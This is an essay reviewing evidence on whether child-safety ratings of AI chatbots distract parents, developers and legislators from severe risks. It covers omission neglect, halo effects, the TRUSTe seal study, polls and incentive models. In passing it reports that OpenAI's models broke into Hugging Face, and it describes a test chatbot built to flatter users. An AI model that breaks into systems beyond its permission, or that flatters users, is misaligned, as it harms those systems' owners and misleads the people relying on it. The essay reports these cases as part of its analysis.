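Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the economic argument in a laboratory. In their game, one player had private information and decided whether to reveal it to a second player, who then acted. The first players typically revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many second players weren't sceptical enough about silence, and their stated beliefs matched their actions, so they weren't just being careless. The first players predicted these reactions accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended on their predictions.

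The second players had an easier task than a parent does, because they knew that somebody was withholding information. The overtrust also appeared when players got no repeated feedback. Parents are in roughly the same position on severe risks, since someone who picks a chatbot for homework will probably never learn whether it would have helped a stranger make a weapon.

Consumer psychologists have studied the harder case, in which nobody mentions that anything is missing. They call the usual mistake omission neglect, the failure to notice missing information or allow for it. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments on omission neglect with American students.

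In one of them, 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Half the students read about features such as cornering and frame strength, and the other half about features such as weight and warranty. The researchers then took the comments away and asked which features matter most when judging any bicycle. On average, students listed 2.25 of the features they had just read about and 1.23 of those the other group had read about. So the comments had changed their idea of what makes a good bicycle. The students who knew a lot about bicycles showed little sign of this, although there were only 18 of them.

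If parents read safety ratings in the same way, they would conclude from a card that grades crisis replies and privacy that AI safety consists of those two things. They may be more likely to make this mistake than the students were, because most people know more about bicycles than about AI. But Sanbonmatsu and colleagues point out that some features, such as price, are so important that people think of them without a reminder. Severe risks could be such a feature for someone who has followed the news about AI and bioweapons.

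A parent also has some reason to read a partial score as an overall verdict. People normally assume that whoever is informing them has picked out what matters most, and a parent may well expect this of a safety organisation. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues considered this explanation but thought it was incomplete, since it doesn't explain why experts behave differently.

A larger and more recent experiment had a similar result. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 people a hypothetical decision about a merger. Some read all the relevant information and others read about half of it. Those who read half felt they had about as much information as they needed and were just as competent to decide as those who read everything. Which half they read strongly influenced their choice. According to *Think Your Opinion Must Be Right?*, a news report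 on the study, Fletcher said the people with half the information were more confident than those with all of it.

The merger experiment comes close to the worry about scorecards, but the half that was missing consisted of arguments for the other side. A child-safety rating leaves out a different subject, which a reader could easily consider irrelevant to the choice they are making.

### Whether pointing out the gap helps

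It helped in the third of the student experiments. Ninety-eight business students read three good things about a car, then divided 100% among features according to how much each mattered. Some had a list of nine features plus "all other attributes". The rest had only the three features they had read about, plus the same catch-all line.

| | Short list | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the three features described | 80.8% | 34.7% |
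| Weight on everything else | 19.2% | 65.3% |
| Rating of the car, from −4 to +4 | 1.65 | 0.31 |

(The paper's text prints the two ratings in the opposite order, but it also states that the full list led to the lower one.)

The effect is large, about nine-tenths of a standard deviation. It also suggests that a vague disclaimer won't do much. Students given the short list saw a line for everything else, but they gave it less than a third of the weight that the other features got when they were named. Readers might give too little weight to a scorecard's note about "other risks not covered" in the same way. They are more likely to take weapons, deception and unauthorised actions into account if the scorecard names them.

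Sanbonmatsu and colleagues summarise an earlier study of cameras in which people without much expertise were as favourable and as confident after reading a few good features as after reading many. They became more moderate only when the researchers made them aware that important information was missing. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people are more likely to notice missing information when they are thinking in concrete terms. Readers may therefore be more likely to notice what a scorecard omits if it describes the omission as "Could it help someone grow a dangerous virus?" rather than "severe risks".

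A comparison can make people notice missing information even without a disclaimer. In the remaining student experiment, people who read about a car's three good features rated it 1.29 on the same scale. People who also read about a second car, with six good features of other kinds, rated the first car 0.66. Showing a child-safety rating next to a severe-risk rating might make it easier to see what each leaves out, though parents mostly come across them separately.

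Telling people what a scorecard leaves out may not help much. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) argue in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that people who notice a gap often fill it with a guess, and that the guess makes them feel more certain. A parent who reads "not tested for weapons" may assume that a company this careful with children has dealt with weapons too.

Wright, Clarkson and Kardes (2015) think that people give too much weight to missing information when it is supplied later. In *The Effects of Omitting-Then-Revealing Product Attribute Information*, they had 220 people judge a holiday package. Some saw nine features at once, and whether the last three were good or bad made no clear difference. Others judged the holiday on six features before seeing the last three, and their intention to buy then rose or fell markedly depending on whether those three were good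 or bad.

That is probably right, but the experiment exaggerates it. The researchers asked everyone how much their intention had changed since the first judgement, and people who had already seen all nine features had nothing new to react to.

### What people infer from AI labels

A reader who sees that a chatbot scores well on child safety may never think about weapons, which is omission neglect. Another reader may show a halo effect by thinking about weapons but assuming the chatbot must be fine there too because it is good with children. The usual examples of halo effects involve food, such as an organic label making a biscuit seem less fattening. Naming the missing risk should help with omission neglect but might not help with a halo effect.

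Common Sense Media claims that parents trust a chatbot on mental health because the chatbot is competent at homework. This halo effect is plausible, but the organisation offers no experiment to support it.

*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) is the closest thing to a test with AI. In the study, 478 people read expert guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then read descriptions of systems that help drivers plan, park and steer. The wording made no clear difference to how much people blamed the AI or how confident they would feel using it, but those who read "trustworthy" thought the technology would be easier to use and more benevolent. The ease-of-use result looks like a small halo effect, because ease of use has no obvious connection to trustworthiness.

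The difference could also be due to chance. Dorsch and Deroy tested 13 outcomes and found a difference on two. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce an average of 0.65 false positives across that many tests. Both groups also saw a flattering word, so the study can't show what either label does compared with no label.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a "Trustworthy AI" certification label raised people's trust in a system's competence and their emotional trust in it, and made them more willing to use it. Labels that listed the principles behind the certificate had a larger effect than plain ones. The label vouches for the system as a whole, so this isn't a halo effect. But the larger effect of detailed labels is a little worrying for anyone who hopes that detail will make readers cautious, because readers may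 mistake a longer list of checks for a complete one.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found, by contrast, that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. If that applies to scorecards, a rating from Common Sense Media, which many families already know from film reviews, would influence parents more than a new certificate from an unfamiliar body. Any misreading of that rating would also influence them more.

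One explanation for the mixed results, cited in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), is that labels make the most difference for systems people find moderately trustworthy and little difference for those they find very trustworthy or very untrustworthy. Many parents probably find the main chatbots moderately trustworthy.

In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) looked at what people assume when there is no label. She had 102 people rate their trust in an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant, first without a label and then with labels for low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. Trust without a label was about the same as trust with the intermediate one. Pfeuffer calls this unjustified, which seems harsh because the participants gave their first ratings before they had heard of the labels. They had no reason to think that anyone was hiding a bad result,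 so a middling guess was reasonable.

In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less and were less willing to use it. Grossman and Milgrom's argument relies on this suspicion of nondisclosure, which appeared here only when people could compare the unlabelled system with a labelled one. It wouldn't help with a risk that no rating covers, because people would have no rated product to compare the others with.

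### Website seals that marked worse sites

People have relied on website seals that checked only part of what they cared about. In the 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known company selling privacy seals to websites. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million popular sites, using automated tests for spam, unwanted advertising software and scams.

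| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A visitor who treated the TRUSTe seal as a good sign was therefore worse off than one who ignored it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he looked only at complex sites, which have more ways to fail the tests.

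A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. The TRUSTe seal was less common among trustworthy sites, at about 1.7 in every 1,000, than among untrustworthy ones, at 3.8 in every 1,000.

This can happen when sites choose whether to apply and the certifier doesn't check much. Suppose that a seal costs $7,000 a year. An honest site with a good name would gain $5,000 in extra sales from it, so it doesn't bother. A dubious site would gain $10,000, because its visitors need more reassurance, so it applies. If the certifier then started catching four out of five dubious applicants and kept their fees, the dubious site's expected gain would fall to $2,000 and it would stop applying too. (The numbers are invented, but TRUSTe's real fees went up to $7,999.)

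TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, and by its own account none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaint record. Its members did better in the tests, although three bad sites out of 287 are too few to be sure of the difference. BBBOnLine was also slow, and it eventually closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

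TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. Both accounts could be true, because TRUSTe and Edelman were looking at different things. The seal covered privacy policies. It set no limit on how much email a site could send or what it could bundle with a download, and these were things that the automated tests did check. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, led to 485 emails a week after a tester gave it a single address. (The tests came from SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised.)

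The evidence on how people read the seals is indirect. Hundreds of firms renewed their seals every year, and Edelman cites research showing that online shops with seals could charge more without losing customers, so the seals evidently reassured some people. He thinks users saw them as a sign of good business practice in general, but he didn't ask any users.

The selection problem doesn't affect most of today's AI scorecards. Common Sense Media, for example, picks the products, tests them whether or not the company cooperates, and publishes bad results too. The problem would affect a certificate that AI companies had to apply and pay for, because those that expected to fail could quietly choose not to apply.

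### When the score is bad

The same mistakes can also make people too cautious. In the bicycle experiment, students gave extra weight to whatever they had read about, whether the comments were good, middling or bad. A poor child-safety rating could therefore make people worry more about severe risks, just as a good one could make them worry less.

An experiment with a real chatbot gives this some support. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a banner that also said such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

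Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals, by 0.18 and 0.16 of a standard deviation, and trust in its performance by 0.11. The longer warning also lowered people's opinion of the quality of its replies. A warning about one flaw therefore slightly worsened people's wider opinions of the chatbot. Most of these effects were smaller than 0.15, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect large enough to matter. Some of the lost trust was deserved, because a chatbot that flatters everyone performs worse as an adviser.

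Compared with showing no banner, the warnings had no clear effect on how convinced people were that they had been in the right, or on how willing they were to apologise or make amends. A scorecard might likewise change what parents say about a chatbot without changing how their family uses it.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies showed people a chatbot safety scorecard and then asked about risks it hadn't tested. It wouldn't be hard to do. Researchers could randomly assign parents to one of four groups, all reading the same description of an invented chatbot:

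1. No scorecard.
2. A good child-safety scorecard.
3. The same good scorecard, with a line naming the severe risks that the rater didn't test.
4. A bad child-safety scorecard.

All participants would first rate how safe the chatbot is overall and say in their own words what "safe" covers. They would then estimate how likely it is to act without permission, deceive its developers or help someone make a weapon. The order matters because a question about weapons would remind people of that risk, and in the car experiment a similar reminder was enough to change people's ratings.

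If premise 3 is right, the second group will rate the chatbot as safer from severe risks than the first group does. A small difference might be justified, so the researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would count as a mistake. If the second group's answers about weapons match the first group's but few of its members mention severe risks unprompted, they are neglecting what the score omits. The third group's answers would show whether the extra line fixes that. If the second group gives more reassuring answers even when asked directly about weapons, that is a halo effect. The fourth group's answers would show whether bad scores also influence judgments about severe risks, and whether they do so more than good scores.

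The study would have to be large. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of their warnings' effect on trust in the chatbot's performance, would take nearly 1,600 parents per group, or about 6,300 in all.

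## Whether concern about everyday AI harms reduces concern about severe risks

A parent could read a child-safety scorecard correctly, knowing that it covers only conversations with teenagers, and still think less about AI-assisted weapons because teenagers and chatbots are now what comes to mind when someone mentions AI. Premise 4 would then hold for that parent even though premise 3 didn't.

Many people evidently worry about AI when asked but don't think about it much otherwise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But in a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

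Nobody seems to have measured how an AI scorecard affects attention or concern. The evidence in this section comes from research on climate change and COVID-19, and from experiments, message tests and polls about AI in general.

### Worry and attention during COVID-19

The "finite pool of worry" is psychologists' term for the idea that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The "finite pool of attention" is the same idea applied to what people notice and talk about.

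The idea that worry about one problem reduces worry about others was fairly well supported after the 2008 financial crisis. Earlier research cited in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) found that the recession displaced concern about climate change, and that people expressed more doubt about whether climate change was real or severe. If the idea is right, a pandemic should have reduced that concern much more.

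Concern about climate change in the UK barely fell during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Of four questions about how serious a threat climate change was, three showed no clear change in the answers. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

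Attention to climate change did fall during the pandemic. In the year before it, 0.145% of British tweets with a location attached included the word "climate". From March to August 2020 the figure was 0.064%, and the highest monthly figure in that period was below the lowest of the year before. Part of the fall may be because 2019 had unusually many climate protests, but the pandemic probably contributed too.

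Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) gave more detail in an earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, which drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When people became more worried about COVID-19, they tended to become more worried about climate change too. Because this compares people with themselves, it can't be explained just by anxious people worrying about everything, though a bad month could still have raised both worries.

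The evidence supports a finite pool of attention but mostly does not support a finite pool of worry. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health and sleep, calls the evidence on worry "mixed" and cites studies in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry since 2008. Severe risk from AI is a much newer concern, so it may be easier to displace, and the financial crisis could be the better guide.

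The attention result doesn't apply directly to AI either. In Sisco and colleagues' data, attention to COVID-19 was associated with less attention to climate change and terrorism but more attention to unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic had obviously affected. News about chatbot harms might draw attention to severe risks if the public sees both as parts of one AI problem, but it might compete with news about severe risks if the public sees chatbots as a parenting issue, like screen time.

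The two theories of worry also make opposite predictions about scorecards:

| | Bad rating makes people worry more about chatbot harms | Good rating makes people worry less about chatbot harms |
|---|---|---|
| If worry is finite | Concern about severe risks falls | Concern about severe risks rises |
| If worry spreads | Concern about severe risks rises | Concern about severe risks falls |

If people have a finite pool of worry, good ratings would therefore help by freeing them to worry about something else. The COVID-19 research points towards the bottom row, where good ratings are the problem. But that research followed people who were becoming more worried, and relief may not spread in the same way.

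### What headlines about extinction did

Most of the argument in AI has been about whether concern about severe risks draws attention away from everyday harms. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, argued that the real threat is wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, not an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

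Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

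Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. Capability was how likely they thought AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it. Likelihood was the chance of the outcome happening within ten years. Impact was how significant it would be if it did happen. These are the effects that Hoes and Gilardi report for the headlines about existential risk:

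| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
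| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column allows for the number of things being tested, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

Warnings about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. The warnings didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In Study 1 they increased it, by nearly two-thirds as much as they increased concern about extinction. Concern seems to have spread from extinction to immediate harms, although the equivalent increase in Study 3 was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

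The awkward result in Study 2 is that people who had read about extinction gave ratings 0.42 lower for how much immediate harms would matter if they happened. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the threshold, but that doesn't prove there was no effect. An obvious explanation is that a biased hiring tool may seem less terrible right after reading about human extinction.

But the drop didn't appear in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every immediate harm. Study 2 had asked each participant about only one, picked at random. Averaging the two results, weighted by sample size, gives a drop of about 0.1 on a ten-point scale. There may be a small contrast effect, but this is weak evidence that talk of extinction makes people complacent about bias or job losses.

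Participants in Study 3 reasonably thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones but, more surprisingly, rated the impact of the two about the same. In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial flying, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of AI destroying the species. People who rate the impact of extinction and everyday harms about the same have no reason to apply a stricter limit to extinction.

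### Why the result may not hold in reverse

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether concern about catastrophe reduces concern about everyday harms. The worry about scorecards is the reverse. Ratings from their second group, which read headlines about immediate harms, could show whether those headlines lowered concern about existential risk, but the article's text gives no figure for this. The article does chart each group's average ratings in Study 3, and the data are public, so anyone arguing that crowding out occurs could start by checking for that effect.

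The answer could differ from the published result for at least two reasons. Everyday concerns were already high and familiar, so five headlines may have had little effect on them. Concern about extinction was lower and probably less settled, so a headline could change it more easily. On the other hand, a story about extinction may have made bias look minor by contrast, but reading about a biased hiring tool is unlikely to make anyone think human extinction would matter less.

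Even a clear result from the second group would apply only to scorecards with bad ratings, because the headlines that group read were warnings. Good ratings reassure people, so the group that read about AI's benefits may be a closer match for them, though a story about what AI can do for people differs from an independent body declaring a chatbot low risk. Existential risk is also narrower than severe risk, which includes disasters that most of humanity would survive.

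Some people who worry about extinction think the distraction debate wrongly assumes that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks. Learning about a new way for AI to go wrong doesn't usually make the old ways seem less frightening, and it may make them easier to believe. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, said after the study came out that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that neither the effect on individuals' opinions nor the effect on the campaigns that influence policy had turned out as critics feared.

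He was talking about extinction distracting from everyday harms, which leaves open whether everyday harms can distract from extinction. There is a decent argument that they are more likely to. Slowing or halting the most powerful AI systems to prevent extinction would also limit many everyday harms, or at least allow time to deal with them. But someone who thinks the real problem is how chatbots treat teenagers may see no reason to object to a more powerful chatbot once chatbots treat teenagers well.

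This argument is about remedies, so it could be right even if every experiment showed that worry about one AI harm increases worry about others. A person might become more anxious about AI in general after reading a bad scorecard and support the fixes it recommends. They might then relax when the next rating is better. A survey taken straight after the bad rating would measure the anxiety but miss what followed, so researchers would have to survey the same people again after the better rating came out.

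Price thinks we don't have to choose between short-term and long-term AI risks, and that a community dealing with AI risk should include people who work on both. He acknowledges that time and money are limited. His advice is sensible for institutions, which can hire two teams, but the choice is harder for a parent with ten minutes to read about AI.

### Which messages move people

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that people care more about everyday harms, and they want to make use of that concern. The four work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they want the public to demand regulation that covers extinction too. So they had no obvious reason to hope that messages about extinction would fail.

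A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was most and which was least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative.

Messages about jobs had the most appeal, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

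Severe risks include weapons, so the public seems indifferent to extinction in particular. The mental-health result is also less clear than it looks, because one odd message about AI as a therapist lowered the theme's average. Without that message, the average was zero, so people chose the other two messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst.

This test doesn't show that caring about children makes people care less about extinction. It forces people to choose between themes, so when one does well another has to do badly, even if the person answering would sign petitions about both. It does suggest that when messages compete for the same space in a newspaper or on a phone, a scorecard about children will probably beat a report about extinction.

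Search data in the same paper address the question more directly and suggest the opposite. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI extinction" had a smaller peak at the same time, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose too. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the extinction peak as a side effect of the suicide story, so attention to a chatbot harm seems to have slightly increased attention to extinction. This is only one episode, though, and when searches start from such a low level, a small number of extra ones can look like a surge.

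The paper argues more broadly that anger about everyday harms can produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Public outcry over chatbot-linked suicides might lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, which governments could later use against worse dangers. The paper compares this to environmentalism, which united separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy.

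This spillover is plausible for institutions, since an agency set up to test AI replies to people in crisis could later cover weapons risks, although it would need different tests. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend the strategy but also admit that the spillover is "contingent". They warn that campaigns could stall at parental controls or content warnings that "pacify public concern without building institutional capacity", which is very close to the worry about scorecards. Their message test can't show which outcome is more likely, because it measured what would make people act, not what they would support afterwards.

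A later set of focus groups offers a partial test. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a message. The message started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with regulation. The first part was meant to win listeners' trust so that they would find the second part believable.

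In the first round, this only partly worked. The script supported its claims about catastrophic risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and risks that had sounded like conjecture now seemed real.

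Agreeing that AI harms children didn't by itself persuade people that AI could cause a catastrophe, but it didn't stop them from being persuaded either. They seem to have been persuaded mainly by the real incident. Engagious can't be sure of that, because it changed other parts of the script between rounds and spoke to only a few groups. It also doesn't report testing the incident without the everyday harms first, so we can't tell whether starting with children and jobs helped.

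Its other main finding, which is better news for Trippenbach and colleagues, is that participants in the first round supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies listed in the final version include government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, all of which go well beyond protecting children. If the wider public also supports such policies regardless of worry about catastrophe, a fall in concern about severe risks might reduce support for regulation less than one would expect. Focus groups are a poor way to test this, especially when participants have just heard a script written to persuade them.

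### Polls in 2026

American polls mostly show worry about both everyday AI harms and severe risks rising. If worry about everyday harms crowded out worry about severe risks, the latter should have fallen.

McClain and Park (2026) of the Pew Research Center report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that Americans have become steadily more worried about AI. TechRadar gives Pew's figures on jobs, and Gallup (2026) asked whether AI does more harm than good. The polling company YouGov has asked about extinction since 2023 and reports the results in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

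| What people said | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew) | 64% in 2024 | 71% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 39% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity: liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity: conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

Gallup's figure is a return to an older level, because it was 40% in 2023. Other polls found widespread concern about extinction in September 2026. Common Dreams reported one in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about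 AI itself threatening humans. Harm by people using AI includes misuse uplift, but also scams and fake images.

The percentages depend a lot on the question. In March, YouGov asked about technology in general, and 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 79% were concerned about technology's effect on children's development. The difference between that 41% and Quinnipiac's 73% therefore doesn't show that fear of extinction nearly doubled in six months.

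Concern about everyday harms and concern about extinction rose together, but polls can't show whether one affected the other. The Hugging Face incident and the other attacks on real systems that came to light in July 2026 could have raised every kind of concern about AI. Concern about extinction might also have risen further if newspapers had written less about teenagers and chatbots.

The gap between liberals and conservatives is a reason not to assume that worry always spreads. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Concern about AI ending humanity was almost the same among liberals and conservatives in 2023, and has since grown only among liberals. One possible reason is that AI safety has started to look like a liberal cause. If so, a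 scorecard from an organisation that conservatives distrust could put them off the whole subject, including severe risks, even if the scorecard covers a nonpartisan subject such as child safety.

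## Whether ratings shift developers' work and lawmakers' priorities

If customers look at the grades, a scorecard could lead a developer to neglect severe risks even if the public stayed just as worried about them. A legislature could likewise spend its session on chatbots for children and never reach a bill on catastrophic risk. Surveys of public concern wouldn't show either effect. Most of the relevant evidence comes from nursing homes, car crash tests and climate policy. There are a few cases from AI, but none isolates the effect of a rating.

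### When only one task earns a reward

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used a mathematical model to explain when the opponents would be right.

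In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure the results of only some of them. The employer pays a fixed wage and can add a bonus for measured results. In the simplest version, the worker cares only about total hours, not how they are split between tasks, so a bonus for one task leads the worker to put all their effort into it. Most people don't mind doing some work, so without a bonus the worker still puts in some hours and divides them however the employer asks.

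So if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to offer no bonus, even when the other task is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time. A builder chasing the bonus would rush work whose quality the homeowner can't check.

For AI, the developer is the worker, and the bonus is business from customers who choose by scorecard. Suppose a developer's safety team has 100 hours a month and spends 50 on improving replies to people in crisis and 50 on stopping the AI from exceeding its instructions. A popular scorecard then starts grading crisis replies, and every hour spent on them brings in customers. In the simplest version of the worker-and-bonus model, the team now spends all 100 hours on crisis replies.

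But some safety work helps with both crisis replies and severe risks. If the team makes a model better at keeping to its limits under pressure, the model may respond better to a distressed teenager and behave better as an agent. The table shows how many hours' worth of severe-risk work gets done when each hour spent on crisis replies also contributes partly to severe-risk work.

| Severe-risk work that comes free with an hour on crisis replies | Total before the scorecard (50 hours on each) | Total after it (100 hours on crisis replies) |
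|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Half an hour | 75 | 50 |
| One hour | 100 | 100 |
| 1.2 hours | 110 | 120 |

If a developer has a fixed number of hours for safety work, moving some of them from severe risks to improving replies to users in crisis leaves less time for severe risks. The loss is smaller if the work on those replies also helps with severe risks. But the shift would help with severe risks overall only if an hour spent on the replies did more to reduce those risks than an hour of direct work, which would be surprising.

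A reversal is more likely to come from a bigger team. Suppose each hour of consumer-safety work also yields half an hour of severe-risk work, as in the second row, and the scorecard leads the company to raise the team's hours from 100 to 160. Severe-risk work then rises from 75 hours to 80, although nobody is assigned to it any more. The break-even point is 150 team hours.

Work on crisis replies could also make work on severe risks easier. A team that has built software to simulate users and grade conversations might adapt it to test for deception in much less time than usual. Staff who already care about deception would then do more of this testing, even if no customer rewarded them for it.

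Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus covers all these cases. Leaving out their allowance for measurement error, it comes to this:

**best bonus = value of an hour on the measured task − (value of an hour on the unmeasured task × hours the unmeasured task loses)**

The last term is the number of hours taken from the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one. Suppose an hour on crisis replies is worth $100 to society and an hour on severe risks is worth $300. If each extra crisis hour takes 0.2 hours from severe-risk work, the best bonus is $40. If it takes half an hour, the best bonus is −$50, so society would be better off discouraging the crisis work even though it is useful. If each extra crisis hour instead adds 0.2 hours to severe-risk work, the best bonus is $160, which is more than the crisis work is worth by itself.

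Under the model, whether narrow scorecards are worthwhile depends on how much severe-risk work each hour of scored work displaces, which nobody knows for AI companies.

That number may be fairly small. Companies have other reasons to do severe-risk work, including legal duties, demand from business customers, and employees who joined because they fear a catastrophe. The extra hours for crisis replies could also come from other work, such as building a new image feature.

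Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose a partial remedy, giving easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A developer with a separate severe-risk team would be following that advice. The team's staff couldn't shift to working on crisis replies, though executives could still cut the team's budget.

### Nursing homes after public report cards

In 2002, the US government began publishing quality scores for nursing homes across the country. The scores covered only some aspects of care, so researchers could check what happened to the aspects that weren't scored.

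Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found the pattern the model predicts. After the policy began, nursing homes improved on the measures that the government published and got worse on those it didn't. She found no evidence that they cut staff or other resources for care, which suggests that they redirected effort rather than reduced it. Demand also became sensitive to the published scores, so the homes had a commercial reason to raise them.

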